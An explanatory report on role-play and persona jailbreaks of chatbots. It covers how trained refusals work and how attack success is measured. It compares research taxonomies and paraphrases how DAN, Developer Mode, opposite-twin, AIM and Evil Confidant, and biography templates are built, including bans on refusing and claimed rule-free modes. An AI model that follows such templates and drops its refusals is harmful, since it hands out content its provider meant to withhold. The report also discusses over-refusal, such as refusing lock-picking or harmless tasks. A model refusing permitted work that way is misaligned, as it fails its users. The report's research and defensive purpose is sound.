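# Role-play and persona prompts used to jailbreak chatbots: the template families, the providers' responses and the limits of trained refusals

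## What a jailbreak is and how chatbots learn to refuse

A jailbreak is an input that gets a chatbot to give an answer its provider trained or configured it to refuse. The word comes from consumer electronics, where iPhone owners used it for removing the limits Apple had built into the phone. Jailbreaking a chatbot often takes only a paragraph or two of ordinary prose, whereas jailbreaking a phone takes software. People with no technical background have been writing and sharing such prompts since late 2022.

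Many jailbreaks circulate as templates, reusable texts with a slot for the user's request. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) even defines a jailbreak prompt as "a general template used to bypass restrictions". Role-play templates ask the chatbot to be somebody else, such as the rule-free character DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), or to treat the request as part of a story. These templates sometimes work, even though the request inside them stays the same, because of how developers make chatbots.

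### From text predictor to assistant

A chatbot starts out as a program that continues text. In the first phase, pre-training, developers run a neural network over a huge body of books, articles, code and forum threads and adjust its internal numbers, the parameters, until it predicts well what comes next. Predicting well takes more than grammar, because what comes next in a story often depends on what the characters want and know. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of Linda asking an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants too. A model that predicts such stories well has picked up some ability to simulate characters, including heroes, villains, forum cranks and fictional robots.

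The second phase, post-training, turns the model into a product. Developers train it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting its parameters so that the assistant answers the way they want. They commonly start with sample answers for the model to imitate. Then people, or another AI model following written guidelines, rate several candidate answers to the same message, and training makes answers like the better-rated ones more likely and answers like the worse-rated ones less likely. For most messages the best-rated answer is a helpful one, but for some, such as a request for help with a serious crime, it is a refusal. After enough of these examples, the model also refuses similar requests that were not among them, a learned behavior called trained refusal.

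A chatbot's refusals come from training, not from code that compares each request with a list of forbidden topics. Providers may also run safeguard classifiers, separate models that check inputs or outputs and can block them, but such a block is not the chatbot's own refusal. Providers also write rules, often at great length. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's rulebook as a target to train towards, and acknowledges that training "can never fully cover the space of all possible behaviors". It adds that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on. A forbidden question inside three paragraphs of science fiction could plausibly be such a situation.

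A trained refusal is also a matter of probability. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software usually draws one partly at random; a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Post-training makes an opening like "I can't help with that" very likely after certain requests, but it need not reduce the probability of every alternative to zero. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested this on Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small model whose weights anyone can download. They sent it 50 harmful requests once each, with no template or other trick, and none of their three grading methods counted any answer as a success. They then sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature. By their strictest grading method, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, and an informal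 reading by hand put the share at about 42%. Llama 2 dates from 2023, some of the outputs were incoherent, and the team leaves open how much of the effect is an artefact of sampling so often. The rates are therefore a poor guide to today's commercial chatbots, but a single refusal is still weak evidence that a model will always refuse.

Providers want chatbots to play characters. OpenAI's rulebook, the *Model Spec* (2025), sets a default against swearing but allows exceptions, such as when a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. It also sets a default against abuse, but a user who asks for a roast should generally get one. Providers also adjust the chatbot's character themselves. In January 2026, OpenAI updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model's default personality more conversational, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*.

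Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describe the helpful assistant as itself one of the characters the model learned to simulate, which post-training then selects and refines. They are unsure how complete this account is, and Anthropic is unsure whether it will hold for models with longer and more intensive post-training. But if it is even roughly right, a request to play another character draws on the same ability that produces the assistant, so a provider cannot simply train that ability away. Researchers have several explanations for how playing a role then overrides a refusal.

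### What the model reads

Before each reply, the software around a chatbot assembles one long input. It normally starts with the system prompt, which holds instructions from the provider or the app's developer, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's newest message. The model generates its reply from this whole input, which still includes a character the user set up ten messages ago, unless the conversation has grown so long that the software has cut the older parts.

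OpenAI labels each message by its source and ranks the sources by authority. In the October 2025 version of its rulebook, a small set of fixed "root" rules ranks highest, followed by system messages from OpenAI, developer messages, user messages and finally guidelines, such as the one against swearing. Web pages, tool results, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority by default. Under this ranking, a template saying that all previous instructions are void is a user message and has no authority over anything ranked above it. Whether a given model treats it that way depends on training.

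Someone using a consumer app controls only part of the input. They write their own messages, and in ChatGPT they can also add custom instructions, use the memory feature, and choose a tone or level of warmth from a menu. They cannot edit the provider's system prompt and typically do not see it. A developer who pays for direct access to the model can also write the developer instructions and insert assistant turns that the model never produced. Anyone running a downloadable model on their own machine controls the whole input. These differences matter when reading the research, because a template that works on a model with no system prompt may fail in the consumer app, or the other way round.

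### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), who did much to popularise the term "prompt injection", complained that he kept seeing it used to mean jailbreaking. In his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into the model. Prompt injection attacks an application built on top of the model, and works because the application joins untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt.

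The untrusted text can come from the application's own user, but a third party is the more worrying source. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to summarise a page of kettle reviews, and the page's author has hidden a line in it telling any chatbot to recommend one brand. The user has done nothing unusual and gets a bad summary. In a jailbreak, the user supplies the manipulative text and wants the result.

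Older work does not distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. Liu and colleagues defined jailbreaking as a process that employs prompt injection, and Sander Schulhoff wrote in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking* (2024) that he had treated jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until a conversation on X changed his mind. The confusion is understandable, because in both cases the model has to give some text more authority than other text when all of it arrives in the same stream. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison summarised in 2026, confirmed that models cannot reliably tell their own privileged text from what a user typed.

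### Attack success rate

Researchers usually report how well a template works as an attack success rate:

attack success rate = requests answered ÷ requests tried

Suppose a tester puts each of 30 questions that a chatbot should refuse into a template and submits each one five times, because the chatbot may refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. If the chatbot answers on 60 of the 150 tries, the rate is 60 ÷ 150 = 0.40.

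Many researchers count questions instead of tries, and score a question as a success if any of its tries got an answer. The same 60 answers can then give very different rates. If 12 questions got an answer all five times and the other 18 never did, the rate is still 0.40. If every question got an answer on two tries out of five, it is 1.00. This rate also rises with more tries. When each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request with a 1% chance per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries, and a 98% chance in 392.

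Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which one attack scored 0.89 and another 0.31. The first attack had 392 sampled answers per question in which to succeed, while the second had only one.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly forbidden questions that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreaks. Without any jailbreak, the rate at which models answered them ranged from 0.31 for Llama 2 7B to 0.52 for Vicuna 7B, another small open model, and reached 0.8 or more in some categories. The content of the questions may explain these rates. One is a request for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is about how subscriptions on adult websites work. Of the ten questions about political activities, Chouldechova's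 team judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. A high score on a test like this may show only that a chatbot answers reasonable questions.

Then somebody, or something, has to decide what counts as an answer. Liu and colleagues judged their results by hand, which is slow, and most later work automates the job. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same attacks past three automatic graders. Keyword matching counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each reply a risk score that it learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. The strictest grader overall for translation, the language model Qwen3, checks whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. Pooled over three small models and 50 requests, the rates were:

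| What the model received | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 as grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request translated into a language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Request inside a layered science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Unchanged request, asked once | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Vicuna's replies partly explain the translation row. When the team read them, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The story row is harder to explain and more relevant to role-play. A reply can stay in character and avoid every refusal phrase but offer only scene-setting and no useful information, so keyword matching probably overstates how well fictional templates work. The classifier's zero looks no more believable. Nguyen and colleagues did not check the graders against independent human labels, so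 the table shows that the graders disagree but not which is right.

Even a grader with a known accuracy can mislead. If the true success rate is α, the rate a grader reports will on average be

reported rate = (share of real successes it catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two chatbots that both have a true jailbreak success rate of 0.50, and a grader that is right 80% of the time on each. For the first chatbot, the grader correctly identifies 90% of successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.60. For the second, those figures are 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 0.46. The second chatbot looks clearly safer, but the whole difference is due to grading error.

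A rate should also be compared with a baseline, which is the rate for the same questions without the template. If the 30 questions from the worked example, asked plainly five times each, get 45 answers in 150 tries, the baseline is 0.30 and the template has added 0.10. Each question must get the same number of tries with and without the template. Chouldechova and colleagues put Chu's questions to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 50 times each and at a high temperature, and got at least one answer to 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, with about as many tries. The two figures come from different graders, so the gap is not exact, but repeated tries may explain much of the jailbreaks' apparent success.

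### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless or allowed request, and it results from training a model to refuse too broadly. For example, a chatbot may refuse to write a villain's threatening speech for a novelist or to give a nurse a standard dosage. A chatbot that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero, but nobody would use it. Similarly, a model that declined some of the dating-app questions above would score better on that test but be less useful to its users.

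Providers treat over-refusal, and the milder habit of lecturing, as faults to train out. In one OpenAI example, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply starts on the plan, while the reply marked as a violation first asks the user to justify the business ethically. In March 2026 OpenAI promoted an update to one of its models partly by saying it reduced "unnecessary dead ends". The company had already moved its rulebook in September 2025 from plain refusals towards what it calls safe completion, which is supposed to make replies near a safety boundary more helpful and more open about where the boundary lies. Such a reply can help with part of a request and decline the rest, so a tester who has to mark it either "answered" or "refused" will sometimes find that neither label fits.

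## How researchers have classified the templates

Researchers, companies and standards bodies have published dozens of schemes for sorting the prompts that people use against language models. In *SoK*, a survey mainly about prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) compared 44 of these schemes and found that no two classify the construction of an attack the same way. Of the schemes' 1,488 categories, 709 describe something other than construction, such as the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model.

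Much of the disagreement comes from method. Reading templates and noting the trick in each produces a list of tricks, while using software to compare their wording produces a list of widely copied texts.

### Coding by hand

Liu and colleagues worked from 78 prompts on Jailbreak Chat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks. Three of the team sorted the prompts independently, starting from eight patterns in an existing technical report. They then compared results, merged some categories, added others and sorted everything again until they agreed, a procedure known as open coding. It gave them ten patterns in three types:

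- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but not its purpose, which is still to get a question answered. Its patterns are character role play, assumed responsibility and research experiment.
- Attention shifting changes the purpose as well, so that the chatbot is now finishing a text or working through a program. Its patterns are text continuation, logical reasoning, program execution and translation.
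- Privilege escalation tries to switch the restrictions off directly. Its patterns are superior model, sudo mode (after the command that gives a user administrator rights on many computers) and simulated jailbreaking.

Most prompts had more than one pattern, with an average of two per prompt. The number of test runs reported for each pattern implies that 70 of the 78 prompts were classified as character role play, 62 as assumed responsibility and only one as translation.

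Of the 78 prompts, 76 fell under the pretending type, so that type does little to distinguish one prompt from another. A different coder could reasonably have put the other two there as well, since one asks ChatGPT to imagine a Python function and guess its output, and the other asks it to simulate a "Developer Mode" that ignores OpenAI's content policies.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, drew finer lines within that large group. They gathered 448 prompts from Jailbreak Chat, the prompt-sharing site FlowGPT, GitHub, Reddit and Discord, leaving out prompts that forum users had voted down. Three researchers each proposed categories and agreed on a codebook, and two coders then applied it. Each prompt went into one of five categories:

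| Category | Patterns | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual AI simulation | Superior mode, opposite mode, alternate model | 218 |
| Role play | Defined persona, imagined scenario | 141 |
| Structured response | Language translation, text continuation, program execution | 42 |
| Hybrid strategies | Any combination of the others | 37 |
| Disguised intent | Research and testing, joking pretext | 10 |

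The two coders reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.873. Kappa corrects agreement for luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The coders therefore closed about 87% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement. That is high, but it shows only that two people using the same codebook sorted the prompts alike, not that the boundaries between its categories were right. The hybrid category gives some reason to doubt that they were. It contains only 8% of the prompts, whereas Liu and colleagues found two patterns in the average prompt. Presumably Yu and colleagues filed many mixed prompts under whichever device seemed to dominate.

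The counts also depend on what each team treated as a separate prompt. Yu and colleagues removed duplicates but kept every version of templates such as DAN, so virtual AI simulation may rank first partly because people repeatedly rewrote the same few texts.

### Grouping by text similarity

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) wanted to follow templates as they spread, and had far too many to code in this way. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them as such (for instance, with "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas" on Reddit) or had posted them in places devoted to jailbreaking. As a check, three people labelled a random sample of 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200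 ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly (0.925 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two coders).

Software did the grouping. For every pair of jailbreaks, it computed a similarity score from the Levenshtein distance, which is the number of single characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. It linked any two prompts that scored above 0.5. The Louvain algorithm then searched the resulting network for communities, groups of prompts with many links among themselves and few to the rest. It found 131, most of them tiny. Eleven had nine or more prompts, and the team read these and gave them names:

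| Community | What its templates have in common |
|---|---|
| Basic | The original DAN character and close variants |
| Advanced | Several devices at once, including a claimed developer mode and an order to ignore earlier instructions |
| Toxic | A demand for profanity in every sentence |
| Start Prompt | A special opening prompt that determines how the chatbot behaves |
| Exception | A claim that this conversation is exempt from the usual ethical rules |
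| Anarchy | A push towards unethical or amoral answers |
| Narrative | A demand for answers in a narrative style |
| Opposite | Two roles, the second of which always contradicts the first |
| Guidelines | Cancellation of the provider's instructions, followed by a new set |
| Fictional | Invented characters and settings, such as an evil twin |
| Virtualization | A fictional world, with the chatbot as a virtual machine, that contains the other devices |

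"Toxic" describes a style of answer and "Opposite" a format, while "Basic" and "Advanced" are closer to stages of development, so these names don't classify the prompts by technique. The prompts in a community share wording, and someone then had to decide what that wording was for.

Templates that use the same device can end up in several communities. "DAN" is among the ten most characteristic terms of four of the eleven communities, and "BetterDAN" is among those of a fifth. These templates all use a character with no rules, but they describe it in different words. A template whose author changed only the character's name will normally stay in the same community as the original. That makes sense if the aim is to trace copying, and Yu and colleagues found that many DAN variants differ in little except the name.

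Better software may not solve the problem of classifying templates. Damianakis and Psounis grouped 4,663 attack templates, mostly for prompt injection, using a language model instructed to represent how a text is built instead of the request it contains. Two templates that used exactly the same techniques ended up in the same group 98% of the time if they came from the same source dataset, but only 0.3% of the time if they came from different ones, far below the 15% for pairs picked at random. Each dataset had its own writing style, which largely determined the grouping.

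### Coding the parts of a template

Hand coding and text similarity both treat the template as a single object. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakLens*, instead split templates from Liu's collection into sentences and asked what each sentence does. Two of the authors and a doctoral student in machine-learning security coded the sentences separately and then settled their differences. They used eight labels:

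- scene introduction, which gives the background
- subject characteristic, which says what the character is like
- task operation, which sets out actions to perform or rules to follow
- output specification, which says what an answer should contain or look like
- output constraint, which says what an answer must not contain
- dialogue example
- requirement reminder, which repeats an earlier rule
- question placeholder, the slot for the user's request

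They also counted the labels within each of Liu's ten patterns. In character role play, 208 of the 530 sentences, or about two in five, describe the character. Most of the rest set a scene, give instructions, control the answer or repeat an earlier rule. The share is half in assumed responsibility and zero in text continuation, where nine of the 14 sentences are task instructions. So most sentences in a "role-play template" do something other than describe a role, which its label in the other schemes obscures.

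A sentence count doesn't show which sentences matter, but it lets researchers test this by changing one component at a time. The JailbreakLens software lets a tester delete, rephrase or swap a component and run the template again. Yu and colleagues did the same by hand with a template built around an amoral character called AIM. Removing either the emphasis on AIM's amorality or the ban on refusals cut the success rate by almost half, but giving AIM an ordinary name made little difference. This suggests that the character and the rules about answering contribute separately, though the result comes from one template tested on requests for misinformation.

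*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) makes a similar separation using linguistics. It sorts techniques by the level of language they work on, from spelling up to pragmatics (how a situation affects what words mean). It also separates the technique from the attacker's intent and allows several labels per prompt. In this scheme, the AIM character and developer mode are pragmatic techniques, a ban on refusing is a semantic one, and a required opening for the answer is a grammatical one.

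### Seven families, and a test of their use

The most ambitious of these schemes came out in October 2025. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, combined earlier taxonomies and adjusted the result to fit new data. Their data were conversations, where the other teams had used posted templates. In two-hour sessions, 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome attacked Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, and produced 1,364 dialogues, mostly in Italian. The team labelled these by hand with seven families:

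- impersonation and fictional scenarios, which covers role play, stories and supposedly harmless settings such as research
- privilege escalation
- persuasion, such as flattery, urgency or an appeal to authority
- cognitive overload, which buries the request in a complicated task
- encoding and obfuscation, such as deliberate misspellings or rare languages
- goal-conflicting attacks, which set the request against the model's other aims, for example by forbidding refusals
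- data poisoning, which here means steering the model through earlier turns of the conversation (the term usually refers to tampering with training data)

Impersonation was the most common family, with 696 dialogues, followed by goal conflict with 624. The seven counts add up to 2,296, so the typical dialogue belonged to more than one family.

Whether a study finds two of the families, persuasion and gradual steering, depends heavily on the kind of data it uses. People do both in the course of a conversation, so a collection of ready-made templates will contain much less of either. Their absence from Liu's three types and Yu's five categories is therefore weak evidence that chatbot users weren't already doing them in 2023.

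Giarrusso and colleagues then tested whether the taxonomy helps detect jailbreaks. Few competing taxonomies have been tested this way. They took 91 dialogues in which the attack had worked, showed GPT-5 only the user's side and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 60 of the attempts (65.9%) without the taxonomy and 71 (78.0%) with the taxonomy in its instructions. The taxonomy helped it recognise 13 attempts it had otherwise missed, but it also missed two it had otherwise recognised. The improvement is probably not due to chance.

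The result is of limited use because all 91 dialogues were successful jailbreaks, so a detector that labeled everything a jailbreak would have scored 100%. The extra instructions may have helped GPT-5 recognize jailbreaks, or they may just have made it more likely to flag any conversation. Only a test that included innocent conversations could show which. This matters a great deal for role-play, because many innocent role-play conversations resemble jailbreaks. The team had also refined the taxonomy on the same collection of dialogues that it used for the test.

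GPT-5 did much worse when it had to name the techniques. It found 22% of the correct families on average without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the more specific techniques within families, the figures were 14% and 20%.

### How the schemes line up

The table below matches the schemes by device. Giarrusso and colleagues published some of these matches. The others are approximate because they come from comparing definitions. Shen and colleagues' communities fit worst because one community can contain several devices.

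| Device | Liu and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Shen and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character or other AI without rules | Pretending | Role play, or virtual AI simulation | Basic | Subject characteristic | Impersonation |
| Special mode of the chatbot itself | Privilege escalation | Virtual AI simulation | Advanced | Subject characteristic | Privilege escalation, or impersonation |
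| Story or imagined world | Pretending, or attention shifting | Role play | Fictional, Virtualization | Scene introduction | Impersonation |
| Claimed research or test | Pretending | Disguised intent | No large community | Scene introduction | Impersonation |
| Ban on refusing | No pattern of its own | No pattern of its own | Spread over several | Output constraint | Goal conflict |
| Request inside a program | Attention shifting | Structured response | No large community | Task operation | Cognitive overload |

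The most awkward case is in the second row, where Giarrusso and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, list a claimed "developer" mode under privilege escalation, but say that Yu's "superior mode", which is much the same thing, belongs to role play and so to impersonation. The story row has a similar split, because Liu and colleagues count acting out a scene as pretending but continuing a text as attention shifting, and many templates ask for both.

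Personas and invented settings are common in all five schemes, but the samples behind them are not all independent. Liu, Yu and Shen all drew on Jailbreak Chat, and Feng reused Liu's collection. Shen and colleagues report that Jailbreak Chat stopped updating after May 2023. Only the Italian dialogues are clearly separate, and they come from students on one course.

### Persona, scenario and response rules

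For role-play templates a simpler scheme is enough. A template has up to three parts:

- The persona tells the chatbot who or what it is. This includes a supposed special mode of the chatbot itself.
- The scenario tells it where the request takes place, which can be a story, a game, a hypothetical or a claimed real setting such as a safety test.
- The response rules tell it how to answer, for example without apologies or always in character.

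Each family is named after the part of the template that carries the main device. In practice the other parts depend on this one, since an order to stay in character makes no sense without a character. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), an industry test of how well models resist known attacks, similarly files each attack once, under its dominant mechanism. A single name doesn't show the mix of devices as multiple labels would, but the description of a family can still cover the other two parts.

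Some of this report's category boundaries follow Damianakis and Psounis, who distinguish between a persona given to the model and a role the user claims, and between forbidding a refusal and arguing against one. People can apply such rules fairly consistently. When Damianakis labelled 300 attacks by hand and compared his labels with an AI labeller's, they differed only once over whether something was a real-world pretext or a fictional frame, though it no doubt helped that both used his rules. His scheme counts a real-world pretext as social engineering, but this report counts a claimed setting as a scenario because it serves the same purpose in a template as an invented one.

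The three parts leave out encodings, translation tricks and requests hidden in code. A template may also use these, but they don't depend on role-play.

### One template under three schemes

The most typical template in Shen's Basic community is a version of DAN. In paraphrase, it tells ChatGPT that it is now DAN, an AI that has broken free of the usual limits and can do things ChatGPT cannot, such as look up today's date. DAN must never say that it can't do something. It starts with ten tokens and loses five each time it refuses, and the user will remind it to stay in character if it slips. The template ends with a slot for the user's request, which could be for a few swear words about a late bus.

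Nearly every coder using Liu's scheme would label the DAN template as character role play, which is a type of pretending. Some would also label it "superior model", a type of privilege escalation, because DAN has abilities that ChatGPT lacks. The scheme allows several patterns per template, so the coders would differ only by one label, but that label changes the reported share of each type.

Yu's scheme allows only one category, so coders would have to choose one for DAN. They could choose virtual AI simulation because DAN is another AI model, or role play because it is a character with defined traits. Yu and colleagues themselves introduce DAN as a case of adopting "a different persona", which favors role play. A coder who saw both could choose hybrid. Yu's two coders presumably had an answer in their codebook, but a reader with only the published definitions would have to guess.

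Feng's labels apply to single sentences, so the argument becomes how to label each one. DAN's freedom from limits is a subject characteristic, the ban on saying "I can't" is an output constraint, and the warning about staying in character is a requirement reminder. The tokens are harder to classify. They could be a task operation, since they set a rule to follow, or a subject characteristic, since the template describes them as something DAN has.

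The tokens are also hard to classify in the three-part scheme. They look like a game, which would make them a scenario, but they only punish refusals, so they fit better with the response rules. Either way, the template belongs to the persona family, because the ban, the tokens and the reminder all apply to DAN. The labels in every scheme would stay the same if a request for a limerick replaced the swearing.

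## Templates that give the chatbot a persona

In the spring of 2023, ChatGPT refused to explain how to pick a lock, saying that picking a lock is illegal and that people could use the instructions for unlawful purposes (Fortune, 2023). This was probably over-refusal, since many people pick their own locks as a hobby. A persona template keeps the same question but tells the chatbot to answer it as someone else.

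The persona can be a character with no rules, ChatGPT itself in a special mode, an opposite who contradicts ChatGPT, a villain, or a person with a profession and a past. Users often combine these personas, but each rests on a different claim and tends to fail differently.

### The character without rules

DAN appeared on Reddit in mid-December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release. *ChatGPT DAN*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, reproduces two early versions of the prompt. In both, DAN is already free of the usual limits, claims abilities that ChatGPT lacks and must never admit that it can't do something. In one version ChatGPT answers only as DAN, and in the other it answers every question twice, once as itself and once as DAN.

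Later versions kept the claimed abilities, which is odd. Dropping its rules might get a chatbot to answer a question about locks, but it doesn't let the chatbot check the date. Because of the ban, a chatbot asked for the date could obey only by making one up.

Users called their revisions patches and numbered them like software. Version 2.0 came a day after the original. Around version 2.5, users noticed that certain words in the template, such as "inappropriate", made ChatGPT drop the character. Version 3.0 followed on January 9, 2023, and version 5.0 on February 4. Its author modelled it on the opening of 2.0. Compared with the early forms, version 5.0 adds OpenAI's own rules to those DAN can ignore, tells DAN to make up information instead of declining, and takes points away from DAN for refusing. The character hardly changed between December and February, and most of the new text was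 about how DAN must answer.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes DAN's effect to two behaviours that chatbots learn in training. Post-training teaches them to follow instructions, and a DAN template contains many instructions about how to play the part. Pre-training teaches them to continue text plausibly, and the template asks for answers that start with DAN's name as a label, as in the script of a play. An apology in ChatGPT's usual voice is less likely to follow that label. The evidence for this explanation is indirect because the researchers could not inspect the internals of the commercial models they tested.

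DAN could also fail while appearing to work. Gorrell, in *How To 'Jailbreak' ChatGPT With The DAN 5.0 Prompt*, gave ChatGPT the full template and then asked for help stealing candy from a gas station. ChatGPT readily played DAN, and at one point even seemed afraid, but it would not help with the theft, even when reminded to stay in character. A model can take on DAN's name and manner and still follow its usual rules, so screenshots of a chatbot talking like DAN are weak evidence that it has stopped refusing.

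### The claimed special mode

In the Developer Mode template, the user asks ChatGPT to simulate itself rather than a new character. The simulated ChatGPT has a fictitious mode switched on, in which the usual content policies don't apply and it may write anything, including offensive or explicit text.

Developer Mode templates tend to be long. In Shen and colleagues' collection, templates in the Advanced community, whose most characteristic phrase is "developer mode", averaged 934 tokens, against 426 in the Basic community of DAN and its close variants. (These tokens are words or pieces of words, not DAN's points.) Some of the extra length is a cover story. One line is a reminder to ChatGPT that its training data stops in mid-2021, so it probably lacks some information. This was true at the time, and it presumably served to explain why the model had no information about the mode.

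Prompts that announce a mode probably work because the chatbot defers to whoever configures it. Post-training teaches it to follow developers' written instructions, and a model that can't reliably tell those from a user's text may treat the announced mode as a real setting.

When these templates fail, the model typically refuses outright, sometimes even when the request is harmless. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, combined popular jailbreaks with ordinary classification tasks, such as judging whether a sentence was grammatical or a short text was funny. The version of GPT-3.5 they tested got 78.6% of the answers right without a jailbreak and 4.1% with the Developer Mode jailbreak. Around nine in ten of the Developer Mode replies were unusable, mostly because the model said it could not comply. The tasks gave it little reason to refuse, so it must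 have been reacting to the template, and Salinas and Morstatter suspect that OpenAI had trained it to do so. In the spring of 2023, Wei and colleagues had similarly found that Claude v1.3 refused even a harmless control request when it came inside a role-play template.

A user with a harmless question was therefore better off without the template.

### The opposite who contradicts the assistant

Shen's Opposite templates add a second role that always contradicts ChatGPT's normal response. The user doesn't have to say which rules are suspended, because a refusal cues the second role to give the opposite answer. If ChatGPT normally says it can't explain a lock, the opposite answer would seem to be that it can. This presumably relies on instruction-following again, helped by all the text in the training data in which two speakers disagree.

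Contradiction is a poor way to get information, though. The opposite of "I won't explain that" is "I will", which doesn't provide the explanation. When the normal answer is correct, a character who has to contradict it must give a wrong one. For example, if the assistant says the First World War ended in 1918, the character has to pick another year.

People have also used the word "twin" for templates that work differently, as in the Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023). DAN is supposed to be free of ChatGPT's rules, but it could still agree with ChatGPT about almost everything. "Neurosemantic Invertitis", an invented affliction that Inverse found in some role-play jailbreaks, may be closer to the twin templates. It was supposed to change how the chatbot responded, and the name at least suggests an inversion.

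### The amoral or villainous character

The two best-known villain personas are AIM, short for "Always Intelligent and Machiavellian", and the Evil Confidant. In the AIM template, ChatGPT writes a conversation in which Niccolò Machiavelli asks questions and AIM answers them without ethical considerations. In the simpler Evil Confidant template, the chatbot is told to adopt an evil persona and give unhinged answers without remorse.

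Villain personas rely on a model's ability to simulate characters, which it picks up in pre-training, and some of the characterization may come from a name's associations alone. When Yu and colleagues replaced the names in the AIM template with John and Jane, renaming Machiavelli weakened the template slightly more than renaming AIM did. They suggest that Machiavelli's name already implies indifference to morality.

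In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested the AIM and Evil Confidant templates on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. AIM got answers to 75% of them and Evil Confidant to none. AIM's persona may not explain the gap, because its template also forbids refusals and prescribes how to answer, and Wei's team classes it as a combination of several attacks. When the team used the Evil Confidant text as the system prompt, which users of the ChatGPT app cannot edit, GPT-4 answered 53% of the requests. The character was the same in both tests, so the difference must come from where the text was placed.

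By April 2024, the AIM and Evil Confidant personas were of little use against GPT-4. *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024) reports success rates of 0% for both, and for Developer Mode, when a safety classifier graded the replies. A search for refusal phrases, a more lenient test, put the rates between 1% and 6%.

On the harmless tasks that Salinas and Morstatter used, the two villain personas lowered accuracy in different ways. AIM mostly produced refusals, as Developer Mode had, and accuracy fell to 6.3%. The Evil Confidant produced few unusable replies, but only 60.4% of its answers were right, 18 percentage points fewer than without a template. The template asks for unhinged answers, so this is not very surprising. But it shows that a persona can make answers worse even on questions the model would have answered without it.

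### The person with a biography or a profession

All the templates so far include some statement about rules, even if only that the character has no ethics, but a persona can also be a biography that doesn't mention rules. For example, a user might describe a retired locksmith who taught apprentices for forty years and thinks secrecy in the trade is silly, then ask this person how locks work. The description contains no claim that OpenAI's policies are suspended, and if the model answers, it does so because a locksmith like that would.

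The DAN prompt contains a claim that the model's rules no longer apply. Providers can train the model to reject this claim because it is false and its wording is fairly standard. The locksmith prompt contains no such claim, so the model would have to recognize where the role-play is heading and either stop or play the locksmith as someone who keeps certain things private.

Collu, Janssen-Groesbeek and colleagues (2023), in *Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde*, distinguish their own personas from DAN in this way. Their characters have detailed life stories and personality traits, and the chatbot is supposed to give prohibited answers by staying in character, without being told to ignore any constraint. They argue that this hides the user's intent and makes the attack harder to detect. It does seem to hide intent, but the difficulty of detection depends on what the detector reads, because a criminal's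 biography may look innocent even when the question that follows it does not.

The distinction is a matter of degree, because the AIM template gives the chatbot a character who would be expected to break rules but also states outright that AIM never refuses.

Personas of this kind fail when the character is too thin or too notorious. Collu's team had no success with real figures such as Hitler and Pablo Escobar, because the chatbots easily detected the attempt. The team also tried to reproduce an earlier method that gave the persona a profession and few other details, but the model kept flagging the prompts as policy violations. A job title may not be enough to overcome a refusal. But the models had probably changed since the earlier work, so the failed reproduction doesn't settle this.

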